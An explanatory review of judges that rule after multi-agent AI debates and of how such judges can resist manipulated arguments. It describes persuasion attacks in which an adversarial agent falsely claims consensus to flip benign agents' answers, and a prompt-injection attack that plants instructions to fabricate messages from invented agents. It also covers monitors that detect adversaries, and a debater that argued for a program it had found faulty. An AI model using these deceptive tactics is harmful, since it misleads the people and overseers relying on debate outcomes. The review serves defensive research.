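# Judges placed after an AI debate: questioning the debaters and reviewing the transcript to resist manipulated arguments

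## What is a post-debate judge, and what is it meant to prevent?

An AI debate is a procedure in which two or more language models argue over a question in writing, usually for a fixed number of rounds. A post-debate judge is a model or person that stays out of the argument and decides the answer after the last round. It can decide by reading the written record, a defense called transcript review. It can also question the participants and weigh their replies, which is called interrogation. Its job is to stop a participant from getting a wrong answer accepted by arguing well. Researchers use "debate" for two quite different procedures, and how the judge would do its job depends on which one it joins.

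### Debate before a judge

In a judged debate, debaters argue for opposing answers and a separate judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human to check directly. Two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each agent benefits from exposing the other's mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the first agent recommends Alaska for a vacation and the second recommends Bali. The first then raises a problem the judge might not have thought of, that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks.

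The debate proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treated whether this holds in a particular setting as an empirical question. In their own small test, agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and the contest raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Experiments with language models kept this outline. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two models a science fiction story that the judge could not read and assigned them opposite answers to a question about it. In each round, both debaters wrote an argument simultaneously, seeing only the earlier rounds. After three rounds, the judge read the transcript, the record of what the debaters had said, and chose an answer. In *On scalable oversight with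 weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tried sequential turns, so that the second debater could answer the first within the same round. Both teams compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer to the judge and has no opponent.

Debaters in these experiments often cannot choose their side. The instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) forbid a debater to concede or abandon its assigned statement. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did not assign sides. A proposer defends the answer it produced, and a critic may agree or disagree with it. Researchers have also used debate to train models, as Irving and colleagues intended. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where models learn from AI feedback,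 the judge under one set of instructions must ignore persuasive language and rule only on whether the original answer is correct.

### Debate that ends in a vote

A collaborative debate normally has no judge. Several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and usually settle by majority vote. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version that most later work copies. In one of its examples, two agents count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent first answered 225 and the other answered 595, which is correct. After reading the other solution, the mistaken agent corrected its count of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. After one more exchange, it answered 595.

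Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) define the procedure formally in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*. In the first round, each agent's response depends only on the question. In every later round, it also depends on every agent's previous response, including its own. After the last round, the most common answer becomes the final answer.

Collaborative debate works only if agents are willing to change their minds. Du and colleagues found that their agents agreed fairly readily, and that prompts making them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. An attacker can exploit this readiness to agree. In a judged debate, somebody is expected to argue for the wrong answer, an opponent responds, and the judge decides. In a collaborative debate, the agents both argue and vote on the answer, so an argument that persuades two of them also changes two votes.

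### The persuasion attack

In a persuasion attack, a participant tries to make the group or the judge adopt a wrong answer by argument alone. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) staged this in a collaborative debate by giving one agent an incorrect answer and telling it to convince the rest. After each round, they reminded this agent to hold its position so the group would not win it over.

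In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) set up debates between three benign agents, which try to reach the right answer, and one insider with a hidden goal. The insider sees what the other agents see and can send messages and declare an answer, but it cannot change the other models' weights, instructions or memory. Their trained insider still cut the benign agents' accuracy from 69% to 25%. The arguments don't have to be subtle. In one debate about the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the insider wrote that the numbers add up to 12 and that this was the final consensus. A benign agent that had correctly answered 10 in the previous round said it agreed with the calculation and switched its answer.

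Prompt injection is a different attack, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. In *MAD-Spear*, Cui and Du (2025) hid instructions in the kind of outside data that agents process, such as web pages or résumés. The instructions were to ignore the other agents and produce messages from several invented ones, formatted like real agents' messages and all backing the same wrong answer. A system could in principle catch this by checking where each message came from, but that check would not catch persuasion by one legitimate agent speaking in its own name.

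Debate can produce wrong answers even without an attacker. Wynn and colleagues ran debates among models that were not acting as adversaries and found that agents often switched from right answers to wrong ones after reading their peers' reasoning. On a test of common-sense questions, all ten groups scored 0.8 to 8 percentage points lower after debating than they would have by voting on their first answers. A judge has to distinguish lies from mistakes if it must accuse a debater of deception, but not if it only has to find the right answer.

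### An invented example

Suppose four agents must answer this question. A shop raises a price by 20 percent and later cuts the new price by 20 percent. Is the final price (A) the same as the original, (B) 4 percent lower, (C) 4 percent higher or (D) 20 percent lower? The answer is B, since $100 becomes $120 and then $96. Agents 1, 2 and 3 are benign, and Agent 4 is an attacker trying to get the group to choose A.

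| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (benign) | B | B | B |
| Agent 2 (benign) | B | B | A |
| Agent 3 (benign) | A | A | A |
| Agent 4 (attacker) | A | A | A |

In round 1, Agent 1 works through the dollar amounts, Agent 2 gives the right letter with hardly any reasoning, and Agent 3 makes the common mistake of assuming that the two percentages cancel. In round 2, Agent 4 writes that equal percentages always cancel, that Agent 1 has taken the cut from the wrong base, and that the group is already converging on A. Agent 2 then switches to A, which wins the vote three to one. Ju and colleagues count only the benign agents' votes, but A still wins two to one.

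### What the judge sees

At minimum, a judge sees the agents' final answers. If it sees only A, A, A and B, it has no more information than the vote provided, and it has no reason to choose the minority answer unless it solves the problem itself. Adding each agent's explanation helps because the judge can then check Agent 1's arithmetic. *SentinelNet* (2025), a defense for groups of cooperating agents, includes a judge of roughly this kind, which is instructed to read all the agents' responses and select the most accurate answer.

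A second option is to show the judge only the opening statements. In the example, these statements split two against two, and the benign agents wrote theirs before reading anything from Agent 4. The judge would see Agent 1's calculation and the unsupported claim that the percentages cancel. It would miss anything useful said later, such as Agent 1 explaining why the cut applies to $120. Elasky and colleagues tested a version of this in judged debate with no hidden attacker. They removed the rebuttals and left the judge the proposer's solution and the critic's initial stance.

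The full transcript adds the order of events. A judge reading it can notice that Agent 2 changed its answer right after Agent 4 claimed a consensus, and that Agent 2 offered no new calculation. But the transcript also exposes the judge to every persuasive message that misled Agent 2. Even a full transcript may omit the reasoning in which a debater planned its deception. Kenton and colleagues' debaters, for example, reasoned privately before each argument, and their judges saw only the argument.

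### Whom the judge may question

A judge that may interrogate can question the debaters directly. In the example, it might ask Agent 4 to start from $100, state the price after the rise and then say how many dollars the cut removes. The correct replies, $120 and $24, would undermine Agent 4's case. If Agent 4 says $20 instead, it has made a specific claim that the judge can quickly check. The judge could also ask Agent 2 why it changed its answer. A reply that mentions the group's agreement but no arithmetic would suggest that the switch provides little evidence about prices.

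The judge might instead cross-examine a debater by questioning fresh copies of it that cannot see one another's replies. It could ask one copy of Agent 4 what price the cut applies to, and another how many dollars the cut removes. If the replies are $120 and $20, they are inconsistent with each other. The technique comes from Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in a write-up of OpenAI's research on debate. They worked with human debaters arguing physics problems. In their rules, the opposing debater asks the questions and may quote the answers to the judge, who reads the transcript at the end, so having the judge ask the questions extends their technique. Copying also requires that whoever runs the judge can run the debater too. Amayuelas and colleagues expect future agents to collaborate across different owners, and another owner's agent might be available to question but not to copy.

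The remaining possibility is an outside source of facts, such as a calculator for the price question. Khan and colleagues added a tool to their debates that checked whether each quotation appeared in the original story and marked it as verified or unverified. They told the judge to trust only verified quotations. But a verified quotation may not support the argument built on it, because a dishonest debater can quote accurately and selectively.

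### What the judge may do

In a collaborative debate, a post-debate judge can ignore the vote and choose an answer itself, as judges do in most judged debates. This gives it the most power to undo an attack but also to do harm, because it will sometimes replace a correct vote with its own mistake. A more cautious rule lets the vote stand unless the judge can point to a faulty step. In the example, the judge would have to identify the error about the base of the second percentage before it could overturn the vote for A.

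Identifying an attacker is a separate task. Ju and colleagues gave a monitor the question and the finished transcript and asked it which agent, if any, was the adversary. Their instructions warned that honest agents make mistakes and change their minds, so a wrong answer alone does not prove that an agent is the adversary. The monitor still accused an agent in 20.5% of debates that had no attacker. In the invented debate, Agents 3 and 4 both argued for A from the start, so a hasty monitor could easily accuse the wrong one. Even if it correctly accused Agent 4, removing that agent's vote would leave A winning by two to one, because the attack has already changed Agent 2's answer. The group would have to debate again without Agent 4, or somebody would have to judge the answers on their merits.

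The judge may also abstain. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), which uses debates to test models on benchmark questions, the judge can answer "continue" if the arguments have not yet settled the question. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges gave a probability for each answer. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they prolonged the debate. Before that deduction, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1 whichever answer is correct, while one who says 90% scores about −0.15 when right and −3.3 when wrong. A judge who cannot tell which answer is correct therefore scores best on average by reporting 50%, and a system can treat a probability near 50% as a request for more evidence or for a human.

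### Questions after the last round and between rounds

Here, interrogation means questioning the debaters after the debate ends. Most experiments with questioning judges tested interactive debate, in which the judge may comment or ask questions between rounds. Khan and colleagues added the judge's remarks to the transcript, where both debaters could read them before writing again. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge took a regular turn, and the debaters could also see the judge's current probabilities. Two other teams, Kenton and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues, left judge questions out of their main experiments, citing earlier results or a pilot in which questions had no clear effect on accuracy.

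A question's effect depends on when the judge asks it. If a judge had asked about dollar amounts after round 1 of the price debate, every agent would have read the exchange, and Agent 2 might never have switched. After round 3, the replies can inform only the judge. But a question after round 1 would also show Agent 4 what the judge doubts and leave it two more rounds to prepare a better story. If the judge waits until after round 3, Agent 4 gets a single reply and has no benign agents left to persuade. Ju and colleagues tested neither arrangement. They settled their debates by vote and left resolution by a judge to future work.

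## How can one persuasive participant turn a whole debate?

A majority vote protects a group of agents against one bad agent if the others decide independently. In a collaborative debate, the others read the bad agent's argument before they vote, and each one that switches from the right answer to the wrong one narrows the right answer's lead by two votes.

Suppose five agents debate for three rounds, and the attacker wins over one benign agent in round 2 and another in round 3.

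| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for the right answer | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Votes for the wrong answer | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| What an agent still holding the right answer has just read | nothing | 3 messages for it, 1 against | 2 messages for it, 2 against |

An attacker outnumbered four to one can win the vote by converting two agents. Only the attacker is dishonest. The two converts vote sincerely, and their votes are counted correctly. The first convert also helps the attacker by writing its own case for the wrong answer in round 2. In a fourth round, an agent still holding the right answer would read three messages against it and one in favor.

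Amayuelas and colleagues published a real debate in which one attacker reversed the majority. The agents were asked why C and C++ programs are prone to buffer overflows. The right answer was that some built-in functions don't check string length, and both benign agents chose it at first. The attacker argued that the cause was a missing check on external memory. In round 2, one benign agent switched, saying the attacker's answer was "more encompassing", which changed the count from 2–1 for the right answer to 2–1 against. The remaining benign agent then saw two arguments for the wrong answer and none from another agent for its own.

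### The first measurements

That debate comes from the first systematic study of the attack. Amayuelas and colleagues had three agents, one of them an attacker, debate for three rounds and decide by majority vote. They drew samples of 100 questions from each of four tests, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. One attacker lowered the group's accuracy by between 10 and almost 40 percentage points compared with an honest debate.

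Part of the accuracy a group loses to a persuasive attacker comes from the attacker's vote alone. Suppose each honest agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and all wrong agents pick the same option. A majority vote of three honest agents is then correct 89.6% of the time. If an attacker replaces one of them and votes for the wrong option, the majority is correct only when both honest agents are right, which happens 64% of the time. Accuracy therefore falls by 25.6 percentage points even if no agent reads the others' arguments.

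The change from the first vote to the last better measures the arguments' effect. Groups of GPT-3.5 agents lost 20 to 30 points, depending on the test. Three small open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families, lost 9 to 25 points. GPT-4o did much better, losing about 6 points on two of the tests and gaining 3 and 9 on the other two. Its agents also agreed with the attacker less at the end than at the start.

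The attacker did more harm when it chose the most convincing of several drafts. GPT-4o's small gain on the misconceptions test became a loss of 5 points, and GPT-3.5's loss grew from about 26 points to 32.

### More agents, more rounds and a warning

Longer debates did not help the benign agents recover. When Amayuelas and colleagues extended theirs to as many as nine rounds, agents that had switched to the wrong answer stayed with it. They also varied the group size from two to six. Larger groups scored higher overall, but their accuracy still fell from round to round in similar proportion. This fits the vote count above. A larger group starts with a larger lead, but every member still reads the attacker's message, so extra members don't dilute it. The researchers ran both tests only on the misconceptions questions and with a single attacker.

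They then warned the benign agents that an adversary might try to persuade them. The warning generally raised accuracy and reduced agreement with the attacker, but it did not help every model. They concluded that a simple alert is not enough.

Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions in *When collaboration fails*. Their single attacker lowered accuracy by 10 to 40% and increased consensus on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably prevent this, and neither did simple defensive prompts. Letting the attacker look up documents could make a flawed argument seem more credible, even when the documents were poor. Ju and colleagues report that retraining the benign agents, a more drastic remedy than a prompt, largely removed their insider's effect.

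### A single listener

In a group, it is hard to tell whether an agent gave way to an argument or to the number of agents repeating it. Experiments with one persuader and one listener rule out the second explanation. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested nine models by arguing with them over three turns. GPT-4o started with 55.9% of its answers right on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. After misleading persuasion, it had 27.3% right, about half as many. When the persuader argued for the truth instead, GPT-4o corrected 85% of its wrong answers.

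True arguments worked better on GPT-4o than false ones, as advocates of debate would hope, but the false ones still worked half the time. Oddly, the same model was barely swayed in the experiments of Amayuelas and colleagues. The questions differed, and their group debates included a second benign agent that could argue for the right answer, but neither study shows which difference mattered. If it was the second agent, a listener's resistance depends partly on having an ally, and an attacker that converts the ally also weakens the listener.

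Researchers can also train a model to persuade, as Bozdag and colleagues (2026) did in *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*. According to Ju and colleagues, the persuader learns by interacting directly with its target, a single listener. The strongest earlier attack that Ju and colleagues tested on a group left debate accuracy at 43%, compared with 25% for their own insider attack.

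### Losing right answers without an attacker

Attackers exploit a weakness that ordinary debates already have. In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, all ten groups of agents lost accuracy on common-sense questions when they debated. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, seven groups did worse after debating than they would have by voting on their first answers, and on grade-school mathematics, four did. The largest loss was 12 points, from 40% to 28%, in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents answering MMLU questions. Among agents that changed their answers, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

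An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of social pressure. They tried to counter it by telling the agents to maximize a payoff they would earn for each correct answer. The instruction made no significant difference, and in many cases agents switched from right to wrong answers more often.

Pressure may not fully explain why agents change their answers. A question that only one agent gets right is probably hard, and that agent may have been unsure of its answer anyway. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) controlled for this. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions, and the study followed up on 1,040 on which they disagreed, for a total of 5,200 answers. Only 3,277 of these were stable when the agent reflected alone. The other 37% were unstable even without peer influence. An experiment that counts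 every changed answer as a success for the persuader will therefore overstate persuasion, at least on questions like these. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) also found that agents correcting their own work in isolation do better than copies of one model debating without guidance.

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) studied sycophancy, which it defines as agreeing for the sake of harmony. It measured how often debates failed to end in agreement on the right answer when the agents disagreed at the start and at least one was right. On common-sense questions, this happened in 80 to 86% of debates between two agents and 43 to 52% of debates among three.

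They also had another model score each agent for echoing others without reasoning of its own. Across their settings, this score correlated strongly (0.90) with how often agents abandoned right answers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model had been instructed to look for agents that changed their responses to match others, which builds in some of the correlation.

Their experiments also include an early test of a judge, though none of the debates had an attacker. When a separate model read the two-agent debates and had to pick one debater's answer, the failure rate dropped to between 36 and 41%. Some of that drop is automatic, because the judge must choose an answer even when the debaters deadlock. Picking at random between one right and one wrong answer would fail half the time, so the judge did only somewhat better than chance on the disputed questions. In the three-agent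 debates, adding the judge raised the failure rate in two of four groups, although overall accuracy improved slightly in all four.

A debater that rarely changes its answer can have the same effect on a debate as an attacker. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models debated what was wrong with a plant in a photograph. Grok-4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three. Even so, the Qwen model cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when explaining why it had changed a verdict.

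### Does mixing different models help?

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a different model might catch what they miss. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing one member of a three-agent group with a different model, which was either honest or adversarial. They followed the two original agents through five rounds. The adversary committed to a plausible wrong answer and gave brief reasons for it.

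Their main measure is the share of changed answers that end up wrong, which understates the adversary's harm because it ignores how often agents change their answers. For Llama-3.1-70B agents on hard mathematics problems, the share was 89% in a group of three Llamas, 35% with an honest newcomer and 90% with an adversarial one. The Llamas rarely changed their answers when left to themselves, but they did so more than three times as often with the adversary present, and harmful changes rose from 11% of all the agents' decisions to 40%. By the last round, accuracy was 22% in the group with the adversary, compared with 42% in the group of three Llamas.

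Advice on whether to add a newcomer to a debate depends on the measure used. Nilayam and colleagues calculate a break-even point, the probability that the newcomer is an adversary above which adding it does more harm than good. It equals the benefit of an honest newcomer divided by the sum of that benefit and the harm done by an adversarial one. They base it on the share of changes that are harmful. The last column of the table applies the same formula to their figures for final accuracy.

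| Original agents and test | Accuracy, all one model | With honest newcomer | With adversarial newcomer | Break-even by harmful changes | Break-even by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% | 98% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% | 88% | 96% |
| Llama 1B, grade-school mathematics | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% | 77% | 34% |

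A newcomer improves the smallest model's expected accuracy only if the chance that the newcomer is hostile is below about one in three. GPT-4.1 risks little either way, because the adversary had little effect on it.

The researchers also started with groups that already contained an attacker built from the same model as its targets. They took the questions that every honest agent had answered correctly at first, and counted how often at least one of those agents was wrong by the end. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rate was 13.6% without an attacker and 30.8% with one. Replacing one of the two remaining honest Llamas with an honest agent built on a different model, gpt-oss-120b, reduced the rate to 6.1%. But the new agent was one of the two honest agents counted in that last figure, so some of the drop may have come from it keeping its own correct answers rather than from protecting the Llama. It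 may also have been better at math, and the experiment does not separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a stronger one.

Where attacks worked, as in the experiments of Amayuelas and colleagues, better arguments usually made them work better. Nilayam and colleagues varied the attacker's message from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation, and found no consistent difference in how often GPT-4.1 agents lost right answers. But this attacker had little effect on GPT-4.1. The agents lost right answers on 9.1% of questions with it and 8.7% without it, which left almost no effect for better arguments to increase. The researchers limit their finding to mathematics with easily checked errors.

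### What the judge can learn from the benign agents

A judge who arrives after the last round may find three benign agents in agreement and count their answers as three independent opinions. Suppose each agent is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the three answer independently and all say yes, the odds in favor of yes are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. If two of them copied the first, the judge has only one independent opinion, and the probability is 70%. If all three copied the attacker, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the attacker's own answer.

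The final answers may not even reflect what the agents' own processing supports. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of agents that had given in to a majority. In three of the four models, those agents still represented both the intermediate fact behind their original answer and the one behind their peers' answer. Whether an agent gave in could also depend on whether its earlier answer was still in view. Hiding that answer raised the rate at which one small Qwen model gave in from 8% to 89%.

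A judge can still count the agents' opening answers as separate opinions, though with some caution when the agents are copies of one model, because copies can make the same mistake without influencing each other.

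## How much of the transcript should the judge see, and how capable must it be?

Setting up a transcript review means choosing which parts of the record the judge reads, in what order and under what instructions, and how its reply becomes a verdict. The best measurements of these choices come from judged debates, none of which included an attacker planted in a group of agents. They show how judges handle arguments, but are only indirect evidence of how well a judge would undo a persuasion attack.

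### From transcript to verdict

In the coding debates of Elasky and colleagues, the judge is a language model. It first receives instructions to decide whether the proposer's program produces correct output and, separately, whether the critic assessed the program correctly. It then reads the program, the critic's stance (agree or disagree), the test inputs that the critic worked through by hand, and finally the speeches. Both debaters write at the same time in each round, but the judge always reads the proposer first. Just before answering, the judge gets the problem, the program and the critic's stance again. It replies in a fixed format, from which software extracts the verdict.

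The instructions also set a standard of proof. The judge must find a specific input on which a program fails before calling it wrong, and must trace the program on at least one non-trivial example before calling it right. It must treat the proposer's defense of its own code as biased, but when in doubt it should lean toward "correct". That last rule favors the proposer, which would be a bad default if the proposer might be an attacker.

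A judge can also get material that no debater wrote. *MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a debate to grade student essays. An advocate lists the essay's strengths, then a skeptic reads the advocate's message and lists the weaknesses. The judge reads both messages along with the grading rubric and earlier essays scored by human raters, ideally one for each possible score. These scored essays give the judge a standard that neither speaker can alter. Its verdict is the whole-number score to which the judge model assigns the highest probability. The judge also sees a confidence value for each speaker, but this is only the probability that the speaker's model assigned to the first token (a word or part of one) of its message. That value measures how predictable the opening word was and is weak evidence of whether the argument is right.

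One published coding debate shows how much can depend on whether the record includes a debater's drafting. The program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, or print "No" if none exists. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected only sums below *n*. The critic had already taken the stance that the program was correct. While drafting its first speech, it worked out the correct minimum and saw that the program might fail when *n* and *s* are both 2. It decided to defend its stance anyway, as its instructions required, and called the program correct in the speech.

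The stored record contains this reasoning next to the speech. The proposer's next speech dismissed the input "2 2" as an extreme edge case, which suggests that the proposer had read the reasoning too. The judge then rejected the program because of the same minimum. Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with arguing from that minimum, but both of the critic's speeches defended the program. A judge that saw only the speeches would have seen two debaters agree on a wrong answer.

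### Each speech adds information and a chance to mislead

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, model the judge's decision as a running total of evidence. The question has two possible answers, *Y* = 1 and *Y* = 0. Before the debate, the judge has the debaters' initial answers and reasons, which the model calls *X*₀, and a prior probability π that *Y* = 1. Its starting total is

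Λ₀ = log [p(*X*₀ | *Y* = 1) / p(*X*₀ | *Y* = 0)] + log [π / (1 − π)].

The first term compares how likely those initial answers would be if the truth were 1 and if it were 0. A message *m* from debater *i* then adds

*l*ᵢ = log [p(*m*ᵢ | *Y* = 1, *X*₀) / p(*m*ᵢ | *Y* = 0, *X*₀)].

With debaters A and B, the final total is Λ = Λ₀ + *l*_A + *l*_B. The judge answers 1 if Λ is positive and 0 if it is negative. Each debater can shift the total by at most *L*ᵢ in either direction, a limit Chen and colleagues call the debater's persuasion budget.

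Suppose the right answer is 1 and the judge starts out thinking it four times as likely as 0. Using natural logarithms, Λ₀ is about 1.39. An honest debater, A, makes an argument that multiplies the odds by 1.5, which adds 0.41 and brings the total to 1.79, or odds of 6 to 1. With a budget of 1.5, attacker B can lower the total to 0.29, but the judge still gives the right answer a 57% chance and chooses it. With a budget of 2, B can lower the total to −0.21, which drops the right answer's probability to 45% and flips the verdict. B can flip the verdict once its budget exceeds 1.79, the combined weight of the judge's starting view and A's argument.

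An attacker with a smaller budget per speech can do the same if it speaks several times and the judge counts every speech as new evidence. Three speeches that each halve the odds turn 6 to 1 into 0.75 to 1. If the second and third only restate the first, the judge should have given them almost no weight.

A perfectly rational judge would not make these mistakes. The formula weights a message by how much more likely the debater is to send it when the answer is 1 than when it is 0. If an attacker would send the same argument whichever answer is true, its message gives no evidence and *l*_B is zero. The judge in the example overestimates how much a good argument proves. An attacker's messages are informative only if false positions are harder to argue well than true ones, which the original debate proposal assumes.

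Chen and colleagues prove that competition between debaters does not by itself guarantee that a rational judge will do better than it would by ignoring the debate. The judge can always ignore the transcript, so it need not do worse. But the game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither debater gains by abandoning, in which the messages carry no information about the answer, so the judge does no better either. The proof doesn't rule out informative debates, and it doesn't use the limit on the persuasion budget.

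In their experiments, competitive debate with a real judge did much worse than a single model working alone. The task was to detect mistakes in GPT-4's responses, scored by F2, which penalizes missed mistakes more than false alarms. GPT-4o-mini scored 82 out of 100 alone, but the score fell to 25 when it debated DeepSeek-R1 competitively and another instance of GPT-4o-mini judged. More rounds made competitive debate worse. In cooperative debate, where the same models had to supply missing evidence and concede each other's correct points, the score was 82 again, and extra rounds did little harm. The size of the drop partly reflects the measure, because a judge that reports a mistake almost every time can score well on F2, and competitive debate gave the judge reasons not to report one. Still, swapping the judge changed the competitive score by 23 points and the cooperative score by 0.03, so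 the choice of judge mattered far more when the debaters were trying to win.

### Leaving out the rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues measured what the later speeches add by giving judges the same solutions with different amounts of text around them. They used four formats:

- In opening-only consultancy, the judge sees the problem and the proposer's solution.
- In full consultancy, it also sees two rounds of speeches in which the proposer defends the solution.
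- In opening-only debate, it sees the solution and the critic's initial stance, with reasons.
- In full debate, it sees all of that plus two rounds of speeches from both sides.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a write-up revised in June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal always used a judge that was a weaker model from the same family as the debaters. The tasks were competition mathematics, 976 competitive programming problems with hidden tests, and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require a solver to infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid.

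The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the judge's F1 scores for identifying correct solutions and incorrect ones. Accuracy would overstate the ability of a judge that approves every solution. On the Claude Opus puzzles, such a judge would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Task | Debater / judge | Opening-only consultancy | Full consultancy | Opening-only debate | Full debate |
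|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
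| Math | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Full debate clearly beat full consultancy in five of the eight rows. In one of those five, gpt-oss on math, the judge did just as well with the solution alone, so debate only avoided the harm that the proposer's speeches did in consultancy. On math, those speeches lowered every judge's score by 0.07 to 0.11.

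The rebuttals rarely changed the verdicts of judges that benefited from debate. On code and logic, debate helped three pairings, and their judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94.1 to 99.2% of questions. Dropping the rebuttals also roughly halved the text the models had to process. For the strong Qwen pairing on code, the estimated cost fell from 5.9 to 2.1 cents per problem.

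The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, was easier to sway, giving the same verdict with and without the rebuttals on 86.6% of the coding problems. Adding the rebuttals turned 104 of its rejections into approvals and 28 of its approvals into rejections. Its total error rate barely changed, but its errors shifted in a way that would be bad for a judge guarding against persuasion. Wrong rejections of correct programs fell from 11.4% to 7.5% of problems, while wrong approvals of incorrect programs rose from 11.1% to 14.9%.

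More text from proposers did not make up for the lack of a critic. When Elasky and colleagues gave judges two independent proposers, each defending its own program, the larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly and the smaller one got worse.

These results support showing the judge a short transcript, but the critic's opening differed from a first-round answer in a collaborative debate. The critic wrote its opening after reading the solution, whereas collaborating agents write their first answers independently. A judge that read only those answers would miss the kind of objection that helped most in these experiments.

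### What the critic's presence changed

The judge was more willing to approve a solution when it also saw the proposer's speeches than when it saw the solution alone, whether or not the solution was right. On the logic puzzles, the speeches reduced the Opus judge's wrongful rejections from 21.0% of all verdicts to 2.5%, but raised its wrongful approvals from 16.0% to 27.7%. The Gemini judge changed in the same way, though its wrongful approvals rose less, from 13.3% to 18.3%.

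Full debate cut wrongful approvals by 7.3 to 10 percentage points compared with full consultancy on the three pairings it helped, while wrongful rejections changed by less than 3 points. A good objection gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that would make the program fail or an example grid that contradicted the proposed rule.

Some judges stopped checking for themselves when a critic was present. To measure this, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had verified anything itself. No person checked these labels, and the samples were small, so each percentage could be off by 10 to 13 points.

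| Debater / judge, task | Judge's own solve rate | Checked, full consultancy | Checked, full debate | Checked, opening-only debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B, code | 65.2% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 12.5% | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5, logic | 28.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B, code | 59.0% | 82% | 31% | 16% |
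| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 52.0% | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The two judges in the bottom rows gained nothing from debate on code. They tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. In one debate, the critic correctly pointed out that the program failed when the input was 0. The gpt-oss judge wrote a table of test cases in which the program handled 0 as a special case, although the code contained no such rule, and declared the program correct with 99% confidence.

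Even the judges that checked their answers may have relied heavily on the critic. On the three pairings that benefited, the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's score as a classifier. For the strong Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it got right) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of that gap is a selection effect, because critics tend to be wrong on hard questions. But Elasky and colleagues conclude in their June write-up that the judge was probably just accepting the critic's answers, despite instructions to verify them. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect checking rates in the table, though the judge may have run checks that didn't affect its verdict.

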